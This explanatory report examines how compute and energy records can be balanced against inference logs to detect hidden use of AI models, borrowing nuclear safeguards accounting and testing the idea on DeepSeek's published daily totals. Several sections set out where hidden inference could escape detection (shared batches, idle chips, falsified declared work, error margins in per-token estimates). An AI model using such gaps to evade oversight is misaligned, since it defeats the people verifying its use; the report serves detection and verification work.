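# Reconciling Compute and Energy Use Against Inference Logs to Detect Hidden Use of AI Models

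## What a usage log can miss, and which other records exist

Reconciling compute and energy use against inference logs is a proposed method for detecting hidden use of an AI model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Organisations that run large models usually log each prompt and the model's answer, along with who sent the prompt and when. An investigator who wanted to know whether somebody had used a model to break into other people's networks would start from that log. But the log omits any inference that wasn't recorded, so a covert campaign (a sustained project, such as a hacking or influence operation, that runs on unlogged inference) could leave it looking ordinary.

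Inference that the log misses still occupies accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that run AI models, and draws electricity, and systems other than the log measure both. If the chips worked for longer than the logged inference and all other known work would require, the difference needs an explanation. Researchers call this kind of check compute accounting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, used the term for estimating how many operations a customer's work used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turned the estimate into a comparison between the total use of AI chips and the uses that the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a registry of its chips'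 activities and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Both proposals address treaties between states, and both deal with projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. A covert campaign may need far less, and Baker and colleagues concede that small deployments could fall within the error margins of power meters and similar sensors. The question is therefore how large an unexplained difference an organisation can tolerate before a covert campaign could hide within it.

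### What a tamper-evident log proves

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. In the log that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each entry carries a hash of its own content together with the hash of the entry before it, and a checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. The idea goes back to Schneier and Kelsey. According to *VCT* (2026), their scheme prevents even an attacker who takes over the logging machine from changing or deleting earlier entries unnoticed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking the chain caught all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs by editing, deleting, reordering and forging entries.

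All 500 attempts tampered with existing entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested records that were false from the start. The test used a harness, the program that drives an AI agent and records what the agent did, with a hash chain over its own record. The harness was made to leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified on all 28. Records can also have gaps without any bad intent. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released, its saved records were missing some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

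Auditors distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains cannot establish completeness. For example, if an agent's log lists two properly approved emails, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and never logged it. The log is identical in both cases, including the signatures, so no rule that uses only the log can tell them apart. A checkpoint held by an outside party does not help, because it covers only the entries that the audited party submitted.

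A record with a different writer does help. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a signed log that lists three emails while the company's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a ledger kept outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its surroundings. They checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other on runs for which they had fixed every rule beforehand. They caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

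That result depends on all the traffic having to take the same path. Unlogged inference may avoid that path, for instance when someone with access to the model's weights runs a second copy elsewhere in the cluster. The second record then has to measure something all inference uses, which leaves chip time and electricity. Chip-hours and kilowatt-hours are totals, so they can't be matched one by one as emails can, and any error in measuring them becomes part of the difference between the two records.

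### One request and the traces it leaves

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, at a speed limited by arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to reload the stored intermediate results of everything before it, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts prefill throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of decode. Reading a token therefore takes less chip time than writing one, and a log that gives only the combined number of tokens is a poor basis for checking compute use against logged work.

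The server also usually batches requests, which means it runs many users' requests through the model in the same pass. Instruments outside the serving software therefore cannot readily attribute a given second of chip time to a given user.

| Record | What one request leaves in it | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Token log | Account, time, number of tokens read and generated | The operator's serving software |
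| Scheduler record | No entry of its own; only the long-running serving job, with its machines and hours | The operator's cluster software |
| Chip telemetry | A brief rise in utilisation, memory use and power, merged with the rest of the batch | Chips and servers that the operator controls |
| Electricity meter | A small addition to the total of a server or a building | The data centre's owner or the electricity supplier |
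| Cloud invoice, if the machines are rented | Nothing separate; only the rented hours | The cloud provider |

The operator in this table is whoever runs the machines and could hide work on them. Telemetry means the readings that chips and servers report about themselves.

Scheduler records are less exact than they look. *Value Delivered*, a web page that estimates what the University of Chicago's computing would have cost to rent, uses records from a cluster that runs Slurm, a common scheduler. Those records show how long each job held a GPU but not which model it was, although the cluster had mostly A40 chips in 2023 and the much faster H200s dominate in 2026. The page also counts allocated hours, so a job that reserves a chip and leaves it idle counts in full. An accelerator-hour, which is one AI chip occupied for one hour, is therefore only a loose measure of work.

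An electricity meter registers the work that accelerators do, but it can't show whose work it was. Accelerators also draw power when idle, since their memory and network links stay energised. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models the power of a group of chips as its idle power plus a part that grows in proportion to throughput. Somebody therefore has to estimate the idle power to work out how much of a meter reading comes from actual work.

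### The balance

The reconciliation itself is a subtraction. From the measured use of the machines, the reviewer takes away everything that declared work, meaning work that the operator has logged or reported, can explain. What is left is the residual:

**residual = measured accelerator-hours − (logged tokens × cost per token) − training − research − idle time − overhead**

The same equation works in kilowatt-hours. In nuclear safeguards, the corresponding difference between recorded and measured stock is called "material unaccounted for."

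In this example, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators provides 24,000 accelerator-hours in one day. The log records 20 billion prompt tokens and 8 billion generated tokens. If processing a million prompt tokens takes 0.2 accelerator-hours and generating a million tokens takes 1, logged inference accounts for 4,000 plus 8,000 hours, or 12,000 in total. Training jobs took 6,000 hours, research took 2,000, and restarts and repairs took 1,000. Telemetry shows 2,500 idle hours. The total is 23,500, which leaves a residual of 500 accelerator-hours, about 2 per cent of the cluster's capacity that day.

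Five hundred chip-hours would be enough to generate 500 million tokens, or to keep about 21 chips busy all day. The residual could also come entirely from an error in the reviewer's estimate. If each token took 5 per cent more chip time that day than the reviewer assumed, logged inference used 12,600 hours instead of 12,000, and the residual becomes minus 100. A negative residual means either that the assumed chip time per token is too high or that the log includes tokens the machines never produced.

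The chip time needed per token is the least reliable term in the balance. Baker and colleagues write that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work, the hardware and the software. In one of their versions of the balance, the verifier (whoever checks the operator's records) divides the declared operations by the chip's peak speed times an assumed utilisation. The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that an unusually efficient operator can't finish the declared work early and hide other work in the remaining hours. However, this can cause false alarms. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation and expects the work to take 10,000 chip-hours, an honest operator running at 40 per cent will take 12,500, leaving 2,500 hours that appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming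 only the utilisation that operators achieve in practice, and helping those who fall short to reach it.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats total energy as the sum of the energy used by declared work, covert work and overhead. A meter measures only the total. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator influences. The operator also controls fans, clocks and idle states, so the paper assigns overhead a range rather than a fixed value. Covert work can go undetected if its energy fits within the uncertainty about energy per operation and overhead.

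### Who hides from whom

How far a reviewer can trust each record depends on who would be hiding the use. The easiest case for the reviewer is an employee hiding it from the employer. An engineer may be able to bypass the token log but have no control over the scheduler's accounting records, the telemetry archive or the electricity meter. Where the company rents its machines, *Governing Through the Cloud* judges the provider's billing data highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, and the same applies to the customer's staff. Almost every record in the table therefore remains useful, provided that no single person can edit both the log and the records used to check it. If an administrator has rights over all of the company's systems, the company would have to rely on invoices and meters.

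If leaders hide use from their own staff and board, records kept by separate teams are no longer independent, because the leaders can give orders to all of them. The leaders may not even need to falsify anything, since a scheduler entry marked "research" can list the correct hours without showing what the work was for. The board can still rely on documents from outside the chain of command, such as the cloud provider's invoices and the electricity supplier's readings, if it receives them directly. These documents show how much the machines were used but not for what purpose, since providers by design do not normally retain or inspect customers' code and data. Evidence of purpose has to come from people. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation, but they doubt that this protects against small deployments, which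 need only a few employees.

An operator that hides use from an outside verifier controls nearly everything in the table. Kimpson and colleagues point out that utilisation counters and on-chip clocks are readings from silicon that the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant read-outs and attested firmware needed to make them trustworthy do not yet exist. The verifier can trust a meter that is separate from the chips and that it has secured itself. Baker and colleagues propose metering the power unit that feeds each server, protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras, and inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The verifier also needs to check the log for declared work that never ran, because such entries would explain away chip-hours used elsewhere. A power meter cannot show whether declared work ran, but the verifier can check by re-execution,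 which means running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output and uses the recorded resources.

### Where hidden work would show

Hidden work can displace declared work, fill idle time or share a batch with declared requests, and each changes a different record. Suppose first that the 500 hours of hidden work in the example displaced declared work on the machines that serve customers. The scheduler would show the usual serving job, and electricity use would hardly change, because the chips would have been busy anyway. But the number of logged tokens per serving hour would fall, because the log would contain about 500 million fewer generated tokens than the same hours normally yield. A slow day or a run of long prompts could produce a similar shortfall.

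Now suppose the hidden work ran on chips that the scheduler lists as free. The scheduler then reports 3,000 idle hours where telemetry recorded 2,500, and a reviewer who uses the scheduler's figure gets a residual of zero. Telemetry would show the activity, if the reviewer can trust it, and so would the meter. If the chips draw 700 watts when working and 100 watts otherwise, the declared day should take 14,400 kilowatt-hours, and the hidden work adds 300, again about 2 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs to measure idle time, because an operator's own statement of it is weak evidence in a dispute with an outside verifier. Kimpson and colleagues treat the machine time that declared work leaves free as an upper limit on what an operator can hide, whatever the power reading.

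Hidden requests are harder to detect with the balance when they share a batch with declared ones. They create no new job and may add no accelerator-hours, since the serving machines are already running. The chip has to load each request's stored results, so a decoding step takes slightly longer and uses slightly more memory and power, but all the requests in the batch share the pass through the model's weights. In the balance, this appears as a small rise in the compute and energy used per logged token, which is the term the reviewer knows least well. A token count inside the serving software that exceeds the count in the log would be direct evidence, but when the verifier is an outsider, the operator writes both counts.

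For some models, re-running a batch may also reveal a request missing from the log. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks. Baker and colleagues explain that the choice of sub-network can depend on what else is in the batch, so the same prompt may get a different answer in a different batch. They therefore recommend re-running whole batches. If the operator left a request out of the declared batch, the re-run might fail to reproduce the other answers. Rounding differences between machines can have the same effect unless the verifier has controlled for them.

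## How nuclear accounting decides whether a difference matters

Reconciliation needs a rule for deciding when a residual, such as the 500 accelerator-hours in the example, is large enough to investigate. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons, have had such a rule since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most of these inspections. Some of the plants it inspects process tonnes of plutonium a year, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

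### The material balance

The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas. In each area the operator takes a physical inventory at intervals, conventionally once a year, and the time between two inventories is the material balance period. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is then:

**MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory**

The terms in brackets give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there according to the records. The ending inventory is the amount the operator measures. Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships out 850. The book inventory is then 350 kilograms. If the operator measures 346, the MUF is 4 kilograms. A negative MUF means the operator measured more than the book inventory.

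MUF should be zero in an area that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. The IAEA treats any other value there as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that handle material in bulk rarely reach zero. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Liquids and powders can't be counted, so the operator has to weigh them, measure their volume and analyse samples, with some error each time. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists further causes: powder that sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, scrap and waste in forms that are hard to measure accurately, and incompetent operators. Diversion by the state or theft by an employee produces the same kind of shortfall.

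Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF measurement error alone would produce. The operator estimates the error in each of the four terms and combines them into a standard deviation, sigma. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

**sigma² = sigma²(beginning) + sigma²(additions) + sigma²(removals) + sigma²(ending)**

The largest error dominates the sum, so improving the other measurements barely reduces the total. The IAEA publishes relative values of sigma that it considers achievable in normal operation. They are 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, but 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores.

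An operator that overstated its measurement errors would make a large MUF look normal. Inspectors guard against this by observing the operator's procedures, checking how accurately the operator measures reference samples that the IAEA supplies, and comparing its accuracy with international target values.

### The 3.29-sigma rule

If measurement errors are normally distributed and nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation sigma. Measurement error alone will therefore sometimes push MUF above the inspector's alarm threshold. A threshold of 1.645 sigma gives, on average, one false alarm in twenty balances, because a normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5 per cent of the time. The test is one-sided because only a positive MUF suggests a loss.

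Now suppose that an amount L is missing, so that MUF varies around L instead. If L equals the threshold, the inspector has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the loss, because errors push MUF below the threshold as often as above it. For a 95 per cent chance, L has to lie another 1.645 sigma higher:

**L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma**

The probability of detecting a loss of size L is Φ(L/sigma − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A loss of one sigma sets off the alarm about 26 per cent of the time.

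The factor of 3.29 depends on the error rates that the inspector accepts. It falls to 2.93 if 90 per cent detection is enough, and rises to 3.97 if the inspector wants 95 per cent detection with only 1 per cent false alarms. A lower threshold detects smaller losses but causes more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues point out that false alarms interrupt the plant's work and may lead operators to ignore alarms or switch off the detection system. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues for accepting more of them. He compares the occasional false alarm to airport security after the attacks of September 2001, when most people came to tolerate checks they would previously have refused.

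### How much loss matters, and how soon

The 3.29-sigma rule gives the smallest loss that a balance reliably detects. Whether that is small enough depends on how much a diverter needs. The IAEA calls this amount the significant quantity and defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers these values too high. He cites a report from his own organisation, the NRDC, that proposed cutting both by a factor of about eight, to roughly one kilogram for plutonium.

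Inspectors also have to detect the loss in time. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components. It aims to detect a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month if the material has not been in a reactor or has already been separated from spent fuel, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is one year. The agency's advisory group on safeguards recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

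According to Cochran, the advisory group submitted these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes detection time as a parameter for planning how often to inspect. A plant may therefore keep operating even if inspectors cannot meet the goals there.

### A large reprocessing plant

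Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to take 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that fuel is plutonium, which makes 8,000 kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant: an uncertainty of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If sigma is 80 kilograms, an annual balance reliably detects a loss of 263 kilograms, enough for about 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses have these chances of setting off the alarm:

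| Plutonium missing in a year | In significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The annual balance is close to useless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium. Detecting that loss with 95 per cent probability would require a sigma of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant. The IAEA's expected value for sigma is more than thirty times as large.

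Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially this calculation in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller multiplied 3.29 by the relative measurement error and the plant's throughput between inventories to get 246 kilograms. That figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes instead of 8, but the two results otherwise agree.

Lyman returned to Miller's argument fifteen years later to see whether better instruments had made it obsolete. He found that the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1 per cent in 2001, and the agency's later glossary gives the same value. Kuperman and colleagues report that Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave Rokkasho far from the goal. At 0.7 per cent, the smallest reliably detectable loss is still 184 kilograms.

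For a time the IAEA used the result of Miller's formula as a more modest target for its inspectors. Lyman writes that the agency had dropped this target from its criteria by 1991. Some observers saw this as an attempt to tighten standards, but he suggests that it could equally have served to hide how little conventional accounting detects.

### Shorter periods, smaller areas and cameras

One reply to Miller is to balance the books more often, so that less material passes through the plant in each period. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms evenly over 52 weeks, 154 kilograms would pass through each week and a 1 per cent sigma would be 1.5 kilograms. The smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to 5 kilograms, below the significant quantity. Miller himself showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But Lyman notes that staff at a large plant need about a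 week to clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve anomalies. A plant that took a full inventory every week would therefore have no time to operate.

Near-real-time accounting is meant to avoid the shutdown by measuring material while it is still in the process, but those measurements are less exact. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6 per cent for one such system at Rokkasho. If an area contains 100 kilograms at the start and end of the week, and both measurements carry independent errors of 6 per cent, the two inventories alone give a sigma of 8.5 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 28 kilograms. Smaller balance areas also reduce the throughput in each balance, but they require measurements at every internal boundary, and a diverter can take a little from each area.

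Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Fifty-two weekly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produce two or three a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 per cent, the inspector must raise the weekly threshold from 1.645 to about 3.1 sigma. The inspector can then reliably detect only losses of at least 4.7 sigma, which is 7.3 kilograms in the weekly example, just below the significant quantity.

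Inspectors also use containment and surveillance, mainly seals on tanks and cameras over fuel ponds and transfer points. A camera records individual movements instead of a total, so a large sigma doesn't hide small movements. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) still treats accounting as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as complements to it. One reason, according to Kuperman and colleagues, is that a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that seals and cameras can't cover large parts of it. Johnson wanted to add inspections at short notice and at random times, but nobody had put those measures into practice when Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014.

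### Random error, systematic error and slow losses

How much repeated measurement helps depends on the kind of error. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a nuclear accounting toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the error model in common use at the IAEA:

**measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)**

Here r is the random error, which changes with each measurement. The systematic error s, for example from a badly calibrated scale, stays the same until the next calibration.

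Suppose a plant measures its 8,000 kilograms of material in 100 batches of 80. A random error of 1 per cent is 0.8 kilograms per batch. Because some batches read high and others low, the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of batches and reaches 8 kilograms. A systematic error of 1 per cent shifts every batch in the same direction, so it adds up to 80 kilograms. The smallest loss the plant could reliably detect is 26 kilograms with the random error alone and 263 kilograms with the systematic error alone. Dividing the material into more batches would not reduce the second figure.

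This matters most for slow losses. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if someone removes a significant quantity at once, and protracted if someone removes it in small amounts over a balance period. A diverter who takes 8 kilograms evenly over a year removes 0.15 kilograms a week. That is a tenth of sigma in the weekly example, so a single week's test would almost never detect it.

Sequential tests combine the results of successive periods. The simplest adds the MUFs together. Because each period's ending inventory is also the next one's beginning inventory, errors in the inventories between the first and the last cancel out of the total. If the remaining errors are random, a steady loss of d sigma per week adds up to n × d sigma after n weeks, while the error grows only to √n sigma. An inspector who makes one test at the end will have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss when

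**n = (3.29 / d)²**

A loss of one sigma a week takes 11 weeks to reach that point, half a sigma takes 43 weeks, and a tenth of a sigma takes more than 20 years.

In a plain running total, earlier negative MUFs can mask a loss that starts late. Page's test deals with this by subtracting a small allowance from each period's result and resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. Shoman's toolkit rescales the MUFs and makes them independent of each other before applying the test. Consecutive MUFs are otherwise correlated, because an error in the inventory they share raises one and lowers the other.

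These tests cannot distinguish a constant systematic error from a steady loss of the same size, because both accumulate at the same rate. A scale that reads outgoing plutonium 1 per cent too low produces the same steady drift in MUF as a thief who takes 1 per cent of every batch. Telling the two apart requires recalibrating the scale or measuring with a different instrument.

### When the operator falsifies the records

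This section has so far assumed that the operator's figures are honest, but a state that diverts material can also make its operator falsify them. The IAEA therefore distinguishes two forms of concealment. In "diversion into MUF", the diverter leaves the shortfall in the books and relies on measurement error to explain it. In "diversion into D", the operator overstates shipments or waste, or understates receipts, so that MUF stays near zero however much is missing.

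D is the difference between the operator's declared values and the inspectors' own measurements. Inspectors estimate it by measuring a random sample of containers and scaling the average discrepancy up to the whole inventory. Suppose the books show 1,000 kilograms, and the operator removes 8 but still declares an ending inventory of 1,000, so MUF is zero. The inspectors find that the sampled containers hold on average 0.8 per cent less than declared, or 8 kilograms across the inventory. Because the balance equation subtracts the ending inventory, this overstatement makes D minus 8, and MUF − D is 0 − (−8), or 8 kilograms. This is the MUF that the inspectors' measurements would have given, and it reveals the whole loss even if the operator split it between the two methods.

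The statistic has its own sigma, which includes the inspectors' measurement errors and the chance variation in which containers they sample. If the operator had emptied one container instead of taking a little from each, a small sample could easily miss the empty one.

### Losses at THORP and Tokai

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a feed pipe leaked next to one of the two vessels in which the plant measured incoming material. According to Lyman, the pipe lost 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Nobody noticed for eight months, and several of the safety indicators that should have detected the leak were faulty. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department found an abnormal gap between the amount of material shipped to the plant and the amount measured there, and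 a month later staff confirmed that there was a leak.

Accounting therefore detected a loss that other instruments had missed, but it took many times longer than the one-month goal. Four years earlier, the plant's owner and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the owner said its accounting system was not designed to track material that closely. Nobody had been trying to hide the plutonium, and an annual balance at a plant of Rokkasho's size would not reliably detect even a 190-kilogram loss.

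At a fuel fabrication plant that opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The plutonium was probably still in the plant, where powder had been sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures used to handle it. The operator could measure the stuck powder from outside, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms. Lyman writes that even if all 69 kilograms were in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not exclude with 95 per cent confidence that somebody had diverted a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. In November 1996, after spending 100 million dollars on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues note that this was still not below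 one significant quantity.

An operator who can add new terms to the balance after seeing the result can shrink almost any difference, as happened at an older reprocessing plant at Tokai. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than its incoming spent fuel was estimated to contain, nearly 3 per cent of the total since 1977. A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by attributing 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to the fuel's metal cladding. All three explanations are physically plausible, but Lyman doubts that anyone could have derived such precise figures, because plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure.

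### From plutonium to accelerator-hours

Most of the terms have a counterpart in a computing cluster:

| Nuclear accounting | Computing |
|---|---|
| Material balance area | A cluster, or a group of servers behind one meter |
| Material balance period | The day or month over which the reviewer adds up the records |
| Additions | Accelerator-hours that the machines provided, or metered energy |
| Removals | Hours or energy that declared work, idle time and overhead explain |
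| MUF | The residual |
| Sigma | The spread of the residual when nobody is hiding work |
| Material stuck in equipment | Restarts, failed jobs and other poorly measured overhead |
| Systematic error | A wrong estimate of the chip time needed per token |
| Significant quantity | The computation that a covert campaign needs |
| Operator–inspector difference, D | The gap between declared work and the work that re-execution confirms |

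Chips can be counted like sealed fuel assemblies, so any missing chip needs an explanation. Measuring the work they did is like measuring bulk nuclear material, because the result has a standard error, sigma. In the earlier example of 1,000 accelerators, logged inference accounted for 12,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose the estimate of chip time per token has a standard error of 5 per cent and everything else is exact. Sigma is then 600 hours a day and the alarm threshold is 987 hours, so the residual of 500 hours would not set off an alarm. The smallest reliably detectable use is 1,974 hours a day, equivalent to 82 chips running full time.

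If the error varied randomly from day to day, a 30-day balance could reliably detect as little as about 10,800 hidden chip-hours, or 15 chips running throughout. If the estimate is wrong by the same proportion every day, the detection threshold stays at 82 chips, or about 59,000 chip-hours over the month. A reviewer looking for a small, steady campaign would therefore gain more from a better estimate of the compute used per token than from logs covering a longer period.

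The analogy fails in several ways. The first is that computation leaves no stock, so the beginning and ending inventories are both zero and the balance consists entirely of flows. The operator at Tokai could open the gloveboxes years later and recover the plutonium, but nobody can recover last month's accelerator-hours and measure them again. A reviewer can rerun declared work if the operator saved the inputs, but this does not show what else the chips were doing.

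Unused accelerator-hours also can't be saved for later, whereas a thief can hoard plutonium a few grams at a time until there is enough for a weapon. Nobody can measure idle time afterwards, so the reviewer needs a record made while the chips were idle.

Plutonium is also conserved as it moves through a plant, apart from slow radioactive decay, whereas the reviewer has to estimate how much chip time the logged tokens required. The closest nuclear parallel is the estimate of how much plutonium the spent fuel at Tokai contained, which was the starting point for the 206-kilogram gap.

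The time available for detection also differs. Stolen plutonium must be processed further before it can do harm, and the IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium roughly reflects that delay. Hidden inference produces usable output within seconds, so a monthly balance could reveal a short campaign only after it had ended.

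## How closely tokens, accelerator-hours and energy agree in working systems

The 5 per cent error in the reviewer's estimate of chip time per token, used in the example of the 1,000-chip cluster, was only illustrative. The real error depends on how well token counts in a log predict the machine time and electricity that a working service uses. Few companies publish enough to check this. The most complete account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released one day's totals for its whole inference service.

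### One day at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces an account of 24 hours of use of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, starting at noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. The models took in 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens through the website, the app and the API. They occupied an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, for a total of 43,536 accelerator-hours. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* copies the same account, with identical token and node counts.

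DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate groups of nodes. A prefill node took in about 73,700 input tokens per second and a decode node generated about 14,800. The overview attributes these rates to "each H800", but they fit the totals only if they refer to a node of eight chips. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the machine time that the tokens explain is:

**prefill: 608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400) = 95.5 node-days**

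**decode: 168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400) = 131.4 node-days**

The sum is 226.9 node-days, and the recorded total is 226.75. The difference is about 0.05 per cent. Rounding alone could cause a larger one, since a true decode rate of 14,750 or 14,850 would change the sum by 0.4 node-days.

The match is weak evidence that the log was complete. DeepSeek probably calculated the two rates by dividing the day's tokens by the day's node time. If so, dividing the tokens by the rates just reproduces the node time. If somebody had used a tenth of the decode nodes' time for unlogged work, the nodes would have produced fewer logged tokens per second and DeepSeek would have published a lower average, but the calculated node time would still have matched.

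A meaningful test needs a figure for accelerator-hours per token from a separate source. The closest available figures come from the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The team, which develops open-source serving software, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100 chips with prompts whose length it chose. The paper also lists the throughput in DeepSeek's own profile, a detailed recording of the system under test conditions.

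Both sets of prefill figures include only tokens that the machines actually processed. DeepSeek stores the intermediate results for text its models have already processed, so when a new prompt repeats that text, the system loads the results from disk. It did this for 342 billion input tokens, or 56.3 per cent of the total, which left 266 billion for prefill.

| Source of the rates | Prefill, tokens per second per node | Decode, tokens per second per node | Node-days explained | Residual |
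|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's averages for the day | 73,700 (including cached tokens) | 14,800 | 226.9 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek's profile | 62,713 | 18,598 | 153.6 | 73.1 (32%) |
| Outside test on H100s | 50,302 | 17,373 | 173.1 | 53.6 (24%) |

When the rates come from sources other than the day's totals, a quarter to a third of the machine time is unexplained. The larger unexplained share is about 14,000 accelerator-hours, enough to generate 94 billion tokens at the day's average decode rate.

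The test conditions were easier than real service, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek was hiding work. The SGLang Team measured each phase as if the other had unlimited machines, gave every prompt the same length, and simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques for speeding up decode instead of running it. Its H100s also have faster links between chips than DeepSeek's H800s. In production, requests arrive unevenly and vary in length, and some nodes wait for others. Production prefill ran at 51 per cent of the profile's speed and decode at 80 per cent.

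A reviewer could correct for this shortfall if it stayed the same from day to day, but one day's totals cannot show whether it does. A sudden rise equal to 10 per cent of machine time would stand out if the shortfall normally varied by only 2 per cent, but not if it often varied by 10 per cent.

To estimate independently how much accelerator time and energy each token takes, a reviewer would need a test on the operator's type of machine, with the same software version and number format, in which the reviewer knows every request. The test would have to reproduce the service's mix of prompt lengths, answer lengths and cached text, at busy and quiet hours. Baker and colleagues list a more general version of this as an open research problem: predicting the best utilisation the chips could reach, and the power they would then draw, from a description of the work and the cluster.

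A change in the cached share alone can make accelerator-hours disagree with the token count. If 50 per cent of the input had come from the cache instead of 56.3, prefill would have needed about 14 more node-days at the day's average speed, or 6 per cent of the total, for the same number of logged tokens. The log therefore has to record cached and processed tokens separately.

### Why equal token counts use different amounts of energy

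Token counts are a poor guide to energy because a server spends some of it once per request or once per batch. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the energy of a batch as a fixed amount plus an amount for each decoding step:

**energy = fixed energy + number of output tokens per request × energy per step**

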